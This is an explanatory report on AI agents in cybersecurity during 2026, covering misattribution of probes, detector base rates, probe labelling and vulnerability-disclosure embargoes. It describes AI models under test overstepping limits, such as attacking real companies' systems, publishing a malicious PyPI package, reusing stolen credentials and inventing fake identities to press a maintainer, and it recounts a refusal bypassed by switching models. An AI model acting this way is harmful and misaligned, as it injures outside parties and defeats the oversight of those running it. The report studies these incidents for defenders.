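When Google announced in May 2026 that criminals had used a language model to find a flaw, it was sure of their purpose but not of which model they had used. Fortune (2026) reported that Google did not name the model and said only that it was probably neither its own Gemini nor Claude Mythos. Naming the model would not have identified the criminals, because many people use each of the leading models.

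An agent can also do things its operator never wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring its models' abilities. Hugging Face was right to treat the agents as intruders, but it would have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI had ordered an attack.

### Why a friendly probe looks hostile

A hired tester imitates an attacker, so the two send much the same traffic. They differ in whether they have the client's permission and in what they do with the findings. A defender watching the network sees neither difference, because the permission is in a contract and the findings are used later.

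Language models probably make it harder to tell attackers' agents from defenders'. Investigators have traditionally looked for a group's habits, such as its favourite tools, working hours and spelling mistakes. Two agents that run on the same model may share many habits, even if a criminal runs one and a security company runs the other.

Software that screens requests to AI models has the same problem. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could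 run on its own machines.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that usually tells friendly agents from attackers can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a system that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000 would raise about 10 false alarms a day along with the 20 true ones. If it wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for the same 20 true ones.

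The same reasoning applies to agents. Let *h* be the share of probing agents that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile agents that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless agents that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged agent is hostile is

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Suppose 1,000 agents probe a company in a month. Ten are hostile, and the other 990 belong to hired testers, researchers and firms that map the internet. The detector classifies 95% of each group correctly, so *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. On average it flags 9.5 hostile agents and 49.5 harmless ones, so only 16% of its alarms are true. If the number of harmless agents grows tenfold and the number of attackers stays the same, the share of true alarms falls to 1.9%, even though the detector still classifies 95% of each group correctly.

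An alarm is still a good reason to look more closely, since a flagged agent in the first case is 16 times as likely to be hostile as an average one. Acting on alarms automatically is unwise, though, because a program that blocked every flagged agent would cut off about five harmless ones for each attacker.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it is equally accurate and also flags the agent, the probability that the agent is hostile rises from 16% to 78%. As with bug reports, agreement would be weaker evidence if both detectors ran on the same language model.

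### Solar Sunrise

Circumstances can also make the wrong suspect look likely. In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified computers at American military sites while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, traced the connections further back and within weeks identified two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum.

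Officials correctly detected a break-in but misidentified the intruders, and so misjudged their motive. The intruders had only passed through a real address in the Gulf, and the timing made an Iraqi operation seem more plausible than a prank.

The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, and people had time to correct the mistake. An automated defender that attacked the apparent source would have attacked the Emirati provider immediately.

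### Models under test in real companies' systems

In 2026 several organisations reported that AI models they were testing had entered or attacked real systems. The operators could see what the agents had done and, in some cases, read the models' written reasoning, so these incidents show unusually well how misattribution looks from the agent's side.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. In each one, Claude was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not say which systems were part of the exercise. A misconfiguration had left internet access open. The table covers the three cases Anthropic studied in depth.

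| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did as signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | Part of a complete replica of the internet | Eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped |

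Opus 4.7 made its mistake because the fictional target shared a name with a real company. It knew the company was real but almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack it. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

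Mythos 5 also mistook real security scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. It had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. One company's scanner wrongly treated the package as safe to install, and the model used credentials from the scanner to enter the company's database.

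Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September, the company thought this explanation was too generous and regretted relying so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

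Anthropic also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The model said that the internet might be real in about 11% of replays without added evidence that it was, and in 88% with it. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the evidence. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27% of the time, compared with 13%). Anthropic had to revise its account of what the model believed, even though it had the model and a full record of its written reasoning. A company that found the same agent on its network would have much less information.

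PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity, so they could not have blamed it on anyone else. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected, but does not say in its accounts whether the other victims had suspected anybody.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and by the next day had found three of the cases among 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August because the first search had missed some of the records.

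### How two companies traced one intrusion

Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. It said it had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it named no suspect and did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was testing its own models and had reduced their safeguards itself.

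OpenAI did not recognise its agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's technical report explains how the companies then made the connection:

1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange behaviour linked to a security test. Nothing yet tied this to Hugging Face.
2. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and warned Hugging Face.
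3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in.
4. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the same storage account and the name of a server belonging to OpenAI.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The two companies had to compare their records to make the connection, and both were willing.

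OpenAI had received an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to a run of the same test, ExploitGym, and advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have reasoned that a hacking test would normally produce suspicious activity. If so, knowing which program was acting and who ran it made a real danger easier to dismiss.

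In the clearest public correction, Hugging Face amended its report on 29 July to state that the cloud company Modal had not been compromised. According to Forlini, the agent had used an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running there. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its statements about third parties again on 30 July, this time in connection with ExploitGym's maintainers. As in Solar Sunrise, it was easy to overstate the role of a place the intruders had only passed through.

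### An agent that invented people

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that misled people about who they were. The institute ran a security exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

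In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI does not report who either of them thought the sender was, but they could judge the code without knowing.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff traced the data to a test run and found the agent's proposed change on GitHub. AISI later told GitHub and the other affected parties. It still cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

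Less is public about two similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error. Meta had promised a full account, according to Fortune (2026), but WUWM (2026) reported in August that the company would not give more details of what its model did. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Google confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during a badly configured test by the security firm Irregular. It is not publicly known whether any of these victims first blamed someone else.

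None of the accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face or AISI describes a victim accusing the wrong company or country. This is only weak evidence that such accusations are rare, because some victims noticed nothing and the operators had an interest in explaining what had happened. If a criminal had run the same agents, nobody would have called Hugging Face to compare credentials.

### Blame inside a team of agents

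Even someone who has all the records cannot always tell which agent was at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could work this out. Its benchmark, Who and When, contains 184 records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the task succeed.

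The researchers tried giving a model the whole record at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the right step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

A later method, *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), was much better at finding the step. It has the model suggest a hidden cause for the failure, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy from 17% to 47% on the benchmark's automatically generated systems, and from 12% to 29% on the systems people had designed, which tend to have longer records. An operator relying on this method would still look for the fault in the wrong place more than half the time.

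The benchmark's definition assumes that one correction would have been enough. In the bookshop example, neither repair was wrong by itself and changing either one would have prevented the failure, so blaming whichever agent acted first would be arbitrary.

The benchmark's records show which agent took each step, but real records may not. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the service that supplied their software, so the login alone was not enough to identify an agent. In AISI's tests, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a single username could stand for several agents.

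### Labels for harmless probes

There is no audit trail like the one for share trading, so several proposals would have honest operators label their own traffic. The simplest is *Attribution of Internet Probes* (RFC 9511; Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman, 2023), which gives researchers who measure the internet by sending unsolicited packets two ways to identify themselves. They can put a file with a description and a contact at a standard location on the machine that sends the probes, or include a link to such a description in each packet.

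The RFC acknowledges weaknesses in both methods. Nobody can verify a link inside a packet, so an attacker could include one that points to an innocent university. Networks may also discard packets that contain the link, which would distort the measurements. A file on the sending machine avoids these problems and is harder to fake, but some researchers can't run the web server needed to host it. The file also doesn't identify who is behind an attack that only passes through the machine.

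Web Bot Auth makes requests to websites much harder to forge. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google wrote its early drafts, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, formed a working group on it in 2025. An agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Each signature names the website it is meant for and soon expires, so an eavesdropper gains little by copying it.

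A valid signature shows that the sender had the operator's key, but not which of the operator's agents sent the request or why. Someone can also steal a key, and the agents that entered Hugging Face used credentials that other people had left exposed. A request signed with a reputable company's key could therefore come from a thief or from the company's own errant agent. The system also covers only web traffic, while agents probe many other services.

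People could answer more of the questions if each agent had its own identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving one to each running instance of an AI system, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone who dealt with the agent could use the identifier to look up information such as safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. But a person who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave the identifier out, and an agent like the one in AISI's test could present a false one. An identifier is more trustworthy if software outside the agent's control adds it.

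Attackers have no reason to label their agents honestly, but labels can still help defenders by leaving them fewer harmless agents to examine. The table uses the earlier example, in which ten hostile and 990 harmless agents probe a company in a month. It assumes that the company ignores labelled agents and runs the same detector on the rest.

| Who carries a label | Hostile agents flagged | Harmless agents flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
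|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10% of harmless agents | 9.5 | 44.6 | 18% |
| 90% of harmless agents | 9.5 | 5.0 | 66% |
| 90% of harmless agents and half of the hostile ones | 4.8 | 5.0 | 49% |

Labels make little difference until most harmless operators use them, so the first to adopt them gain little. If attackers can forge or steal labels, as in the last row, most alarms are false again and five attackers pass without any check. A company would be safer if it used labels to decide whom to call about a strange probe and kept watching labelled agents.

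Widespread labelling could also harm honest people, whether or not they take part. A website could treat every unlabelled visitor as hostile, which would shut out a lone researcher who has no registered key or wants to stay anonymous. Hired testers may also have to work without labels, since their clients want to find out whether the defenders notice an intruder. A company that would rather not hear about its flaws could use the label to block labelled researchers.

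In the 2026 incidents, labels would have helped only some of the victims. The two organisations that had not noticed Claude would have had no reason to look one up. Hugging Face was looking for a source, but a label on traffic leaving OpenAI might not have reached it, because the agents also worked through other companies' services. A contact address would have been most useful to someone who received a strange probe directly and wanted to ask about it before blocking it. Notifying a central body of planned scans could serve the same purpose without showing a label to every machine on the route.

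## Should a flaw found by AI be kept secret until it is fixed?

An operator can openly identify its agents and still keep their findings private. Under coordinated disclosure, finders keep a flaw private until the maintainers have a fix. Developers disagree about whether this embargo still protects users, because an attacker's agent may find the same flaw within days or work it out from a hint. Some want to treat every AI finding as public, while others want shorter embargoes, simultaneous releases, or different rules for different projects.

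### The bargain behind the embargo

A finder who agrees not to publish gives the maintainers time to write a fix before attackers hear about the flaw. In return, the maintainers usually accept a deadline, often 90 days, after which the finder may publish even if there is no fix. The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the report. Secrecy has a drawback for users, who cannot protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about.

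The bargain is good for users if rediscovery is rare and if attackers need time to turn a hint into an attack. How rare rediscovery must be depends on how long the embargo lasts. Suppose other people find a flaw at a constant rate, taking *m* days on average. The chance that somebody else has found it after *t* days is

1 − exp(−*t*/*m*)

where exp is the exponential function.

| Average time until someone else finds the flaw | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
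|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 1 year | 1.9% | 7.9% | 22% |
| 60 days | 11% | 39% | 78% |
| 10 days | 50% | 95% | almost 100% |

Before AI agents, Ablon and Bogart found that the flaws they studied stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. At that rate, a 90-day embargo seldom fails. If maintainers now receive duplicate reports within days, even a one-week embargo may fail half the time. These failure rates overstate the danger, because the other finder may be a researcher who also reports the flaw privately.

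The assumption that attackers need time has also weakened. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how, before fixing a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, Madhavapeddy gave his own agent only a rough idea of where to look. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent found several related problems and built a working attack on a local test server in under a minute. One company's safeguards did not prevent the attack. Claude Fable had refused the task, so Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

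When Madhavapeddy opened his fix for public review, his web server began receiving probes for the same kind of bug within about ten minutes. Scanners have tried this type of attack on public websites for many years, so the timing doesn't prove that anyone was watching the project. But the fix had been public since 14 August, by Cornelißen's account, and Madhavapeddy didn't release the corrected version until 22 August, so anyone could study the fix for eight days while most users were still waiting for it.

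Publishing a patch can also show attackers how to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. In July 2026, WordPress released fixes for two flaws in its website software that together let an attacker run code on a site without logging in. Securonix's *One missing array element* reports that two teams reproduced the full attack over the following weekend. People also used AI to derive working examples of the attack from the patch, and these appeared on GitHub before most administrators had updated.

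### Treating AI findings as public

If attackers probably already know about a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps it from users and from people who could help fix it. The Linux kernel's 2026 rule that reporters must treat AI-found bugs as public reflects this view. An earlier version of the guidance allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find with a widely available scanner, so the new rule extends an old exception to flaws found by language models.

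The kernel developers also think that public discussion produces better fixes. A small private group can test a patch on fewer systems and is more likely to overlook a legitimate use of the code that the patch would break.

Even under this rule, a reporter must not publish a reproducer, meaning code or instructions that trigger the bug, but can mention having one and send it privately if a maintainer asks. Anyone unsure whether an issue is a security bug should report it privately. The private list remains open for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit on a correctly configured system and threaten many users.

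The developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. When a fix is ready for an undisclosed flaw, the reporter or an affected company can ask to delay its release by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and large rollouts.

The guidance is less clear about what a public report should contain. One passage is written as if the report will go to a public mailing list. Under the instructions for AI assistants, however, the report goes only to the maintainers, and just the patch goes to the list.

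Banning reproducers makes sense only if some attackers don't yet have a working attack. The ban would slow them down if an attack were hard to build, but a normal report names the affected code and describes the bug in detail, which is much more than Madhavapeddy gave his agent. The kernel team's evidence comes from researchers' duplicate reports, which don't show how often attackers find the same flaws.

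A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *r* be the chance that attackers will find a flaw by themselves before a fix is ready, and let *s* be the share of users who would protect themselves if they heard about it early, for example by turning off the affected feature. Assume that publishing makes an attack certain. With secrecy, the expected share of users exposed to an attack is *r*. With publication, it is 1 − *s*. Publishing is therefore better only if

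*r* + *s* > 1

If attackers have a 30% chance of finding the flaw, more than 70% of users would have to protect themselves for publication to be worthwhile. Owners of phones and home routers can seldom do anything until a patch arrives, so the share who can protect themselves is often small. The calculation leaves out the possibility that publication brings a fix sooner, which is an important part of the kernel developers' argument.

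### Shortening the embargo

Secrecy is becoming less reliable, and one response is to keep flaws secret for a shorter time rather than abandon secrecy. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced new publication deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep their existing deadlines.

| | Old limit | New limit |
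|---|---|---|
| Publication of high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |
| Contacting an outside coordinator if maintainers don't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed people would write fixes at human speed and others were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Models can now help with fixes, and the company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it gives no figures.

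The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Anthropic will also agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can't be fixed without changing a technical standard.

Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 helps most when a second finder typically takes a few weeks or months to discover the same flaw. If the average is 60 days, the chance of a second discovery during the embargo falls from 78% to 39%. If the average is 10 days, it falls only from almost 100% to 95%. Anthropic's limits therefore make little sense for flaws that several people report on the same day, although they still reduce the time users are unaware of a known problem.

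Setting a disclosure deadline doesn't give a project more people to fix flaws. By early November, only 12% of Anthropic's reports had a patch. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of that month's reports contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but was taking three to four weeks, which is most of a 30-day window. Craig-Wood now publishes fixes without waiting for a CVE number.

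Anthropic says it will include a patch or temporary protection with its reports where possible, and will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings. Maintainers still have to check those patches, since AI-written repairs often fail. Hurrying can also harm users. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations within about a week in November, which suggested that the rush to patch was causing failures.

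Anthropic has not always enforced its existing deadline. In November, some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still secret. It has given the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and plans to publish the reports after that. If it extends the new deadlines as freely, they will have less effect than the table suggests.

### Releasing the fix everywhere at once

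Even if a flaw is hard to keep secret, there may be good reason to hide its fix. Bagnall, the Samba developer, argues that coordinated fixes may still be useful even if coordinated disclosure is not. Language models make it easier to turn a patch or announcement into an attack, so users who receive the patch after others are in more danger than before. He thinks this makes simultaneous patching more important, at least for those worried about opportunistic attackers with little skill.

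Madhavapeddy (2026) goes further, arguing on social media that knowing a flaw exists is more important than seeing its fix. He concludes that conventional embargoes no longer give projects extra time, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he calls for faster patching and releases. His evidence could also support stricter secrecy, with embargoes that hide a flaw's existence as well as its details. Such secrecy is more useful to a project that needs weeks to prepare a release than to one that can publish a fix the same day.

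Automatic updates can shorten the time between the first users to patch and the last. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) explains that the WordPress team began updating vulnerable sites automatically in July. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress sites, withheld technical details while the updates went out. Attackers still had working exploits before most administrators had patched, so many sites were left exposed.

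When many companies distribute the same software, releasing a fix simultaneously requires giving all of them the patch in advance, and any of them might leak it. If 50 organisations receive the patch and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Including more organisations protects more users on the release day but makes an earlier leak more likely.

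The participants also need to agree on when an embargo starts. The kernel's security team counts from when a fix is available. On linux-distros, the private mailing list where Linux distributors coordinate their updates, the embargo starts with the first message, even if there is no fix. Under the kernel's guidance, reporters should therefore not write to linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a patch.

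### Different rules for different projects

Which of these policies works best may depend on how quickly users update. Bagnall points out that some engineers seem to spend their entire careers planning upgrades of OpenStack, which runs large private clouds, while their own workstations update curl automatically. He suggests that projects this different may not need the same security process.

The sole maintainer of a small library with few users can often release a fix within hours. They have little to gain from a long embargo, and public help may be more useful to them than secrecy. The developers of a programming language used by millions of websites may need weeks to test a fix, and distributors need time to package it. Publishing the flaw early would endanger many people who could do nothing about it.

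Projects have begun to draw these distinctions. The curl project chooses between public and private reports based on severity, the kernel bases its rule on whether the reporter used AI, and Anthropic sets deadlines based on severity and how hard the software is to update. Of the three criteria, the use of AI seems the weakest guide, because a person may find an easy flaw by hand and an agent may find one that nobody else would notice for years.

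Separate rules for each project make more work for finders, who may send reports to hundreds of projects. The rules can also conflict when one company's product contains another project's code. Agents could reduce the extra work by reading each project's instructions before reporting, as the kernel guidance already requires of AI assistants.

### Copy Fail and the patch that gave itself away

When the Linux flaw Copy Fail became public in 2026, Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes did not go far enough and shared another patch the same day. He followed the usual procedure for the kernel's networking code, explaining the security implications to a closed list of engineers while fixing the bug openly. The embargo covered only the fact that the patch repaired a serious vulnerability.

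Someone outside the group noticed the change, understood what it meant and said so publicly. The participants treated the embargo as over, and the full details came out.

This procedure relies on attackers not noticing the important change among the many that pass through the kernel. It was never completely safe, but language models make it much riskier because they can examine every change with little effort. There are also more security fixes than before, so a search is more likely to find something useful.

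Rediscovery was just as fast, with Kuan-Ting Chen independently reporting the same vulnerability nine hours after Kim. A 30-day embargo would have made little difference to a flaw that two researchers reported so close together, so the case favours the kernel project's view that such findings are effectively public. The outsider learned about the flaw from the fix, which also supports Bagnall's concern about patches and is a poor reason to publish a fix while trying to keep its importance secret.

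### The PHP embargo

PHP, a language for writing web applications, runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to overload a server, or forcing changes to many third-party extensions.

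At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, and work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation now calls the delay a "structural failure" and is moving towards majority decisions. An outside deadline might have made the team choose a repair sooner.

In August, AI-assisted searches made the danger clear. The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying flaw on the same day. Eight days later, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found the first of the two vulnerabilities, and they reported both on 24 August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* calls Wiz's discovery independent, and nothing suggests that the companies shared their results. But Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Willison reproduces a timeline in which Wiz lists the same model among its tools. Using the same model may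 help explain the overlap.

OpenAI led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers for about two months. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before disclosure. The embargo failed near the end. The table combines Willison's quotations from the foundation with accounts from Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Times are in UTC.

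| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports both vulnerabilities |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers circulate online without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP publishes an early warning and moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
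| 21 October, early | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches |

Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation says they sped up work on attacks. Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the patch in advance. It published early, which let attackers study the fix while other users waited. It did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Both companies were taking part in the disclosure, so the embargo failed at least partly because of the people it relied on. Writing for Red Hat a few days later, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on human trust. The PHP case shows how much such a process depends on that trust when many companies receive a patch early.

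In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) considers the process a model in some ways but says it broke down "at the moment of truth". That seems fair. The embargo kept technical details private for ten weeks after Calif's report, which gave the maintainers time to make a difficult repair. Publishing in August would have exposed most of the web to a flaw with no patch. Many site owners could have protected themselves only by going offline, as hundreds did in October.

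A strict 30-day deadline would also have expired on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix. Anthropic did not make these reports, and its exemption for software that is hard to update might have covered PHP. Still, the case shows that short deadlines for the most serious flaws can be hard to meet, because the central parts of a program are often the hardest to change safely.

The case also tests whether a rumour is enough for attackers to build a working exploit. Several supposed attacks circulated on the evening of 20 October, but the foundation found none that worked. PHP is much larger than cohttp, and the CVE numbers, unlike Madhavapeddy's hint, did not point to a part of the code. A vague rumour may therefore be less useful for attacking a complex program than a small library. However, attackers could have kept working exploits private, and Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit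 the flaws three days before the numbers leaked.

The release did not protect everyone. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. No embargo, however long, would protect those systems, so their owners need to replace the software or shield it from the internet.

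Two days after the patches came out, another flaw in PHP became public before its maintainers had released a fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that the update was still on its way. Attackers therefore had at least 27 days to study the flaw while users had no official fix.

### What data would settle the question?

The most useful figure would be how often attackers find a flaw during its embargo. Duplicate reports measure only how often other researchers find it. Companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare could search their records for attacks that used a flaw before its disclosure, although they might miss attacks on systems they don't monitor. If attackers usually know about AI-found flaws before the maintainers have a fix, the kernel's rule is right for most projects. If they rarely do, publishing early gives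 them information they would not otherwise have.

Researchers could also use attack dates to test whether simultaneous patching matters more than the length of the embargo. It would if most attacks begin after a patch appears, especially if they hit users whose suppliers were slow to distribute it. Projects would need to publish how quickly users install updates and how many organisations received each patch in advance, so that researchers could weigh the protection from sharing patches early against the risk of a leak. Researchers should keep results for small libraries and large systems separate, because an average could hide opposite effects.

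Researchers may be able to use Anthropic's new policy to test shorter deadlines. Maintainers will have 90 days to fix serious flaws that Anthropic reports in late December 2026, but 30 days for those it reports in early January. If the company publishes the outcomes for both groups, researchers could compare how soon the fixes arrived, how well they worked, and how many flaws became public before they were fixed. The comparison would be less reliable if Anthropic released a stronger model in January, changed which projects it searched, or gave many maintainers extra time.

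## Can exchanges and clearinghouses prevent collisions?

Disclosure deadlines apply to one report at a time, so a finder can follow them exactly and still be the third person to report a flaw. To prevent that, somebody has to see what several parties are doing and tell them where their work overlaps. In 2026 the US government, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard each announced a clearinghouse to do this. The clearinghouses will probably do best at merging duplicate reports. There is little public evidence that any of them can stop agents from breaking one another's repairs or mistaking one another for attackers.

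### What defenders could share

An exchange could carry four kinds of information, and each would help with different failures.

| Information | Duplicated probing | Interference | Patch conflict | Misattribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned scans | Yes, if others search elsewhere | Partly, if others postpone risky changes | No | Yes, for announced scans |
| Findings | Only for later searches | No | Partly, if one party takes on the repair | No |
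| Patches and their installation times | Only for flaws already fixed | Partly, if other agents check the times | Yes, if someone tests the patches together | Partly, by explaining an unexpected change |
| Signs of attack | No | Partly, if others preserve evidence | No | Partly, but a wrong accusation can spread |

By the time two companies compare findings, both have already done the search. An exchange can still spare maintainers from triaging the same finding twice, which would waste more effort than the duplicate search.

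A notice of a planned scan can prevent a second search. It can also help a defender recognize that a strange probe belongs to a hired tester. But turning the second agent away can be a mistake. In Echo's test of three models, each model found an average of 48 of the 121 issues, so a clearinghouse that allowed only one scan per project would have missed about 60% of them. Notices would therefore need to name the model and the method as well as the target, so that others could judge whether another search was worthwhile.

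Sharing signs of attack, such as an intruder's internet address or stolen credentials, can help victims work out that they face the same intruder. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July break-in only after they compared credentials. But sharing can also spread mistakes. If Hugging Face had sent its first account of the break-in to an automated exchange, other companies' agents might have blocked the cloud company Modal before the correction arrived.

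Interference on a running network is the hardest of the four failures for a national clearinghouse to prevent. Agents would need to tell each other about restarts and changed settings within seconds, and only the network's owner knows which agents are present.

### The order behind Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with three tasks:

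- coordinate and "deconflict" scanning for software vulnerabilities
- discover vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real
- coordinate repairs, decide which are most urgent, and help distribute patches

The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. It also had to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services.

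AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The order does not require anyone to announce a scan or report a finding, so the clearinghouse can prevent collisions only among the scans that participants disclose. The order itself provides no money.

In July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, had begun receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities. A senior official told reporters that it would keep participants from wasting resources by scanning for or fixing the same flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Engineers from industry and government would then work together on repairs.

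### The path from report to repair

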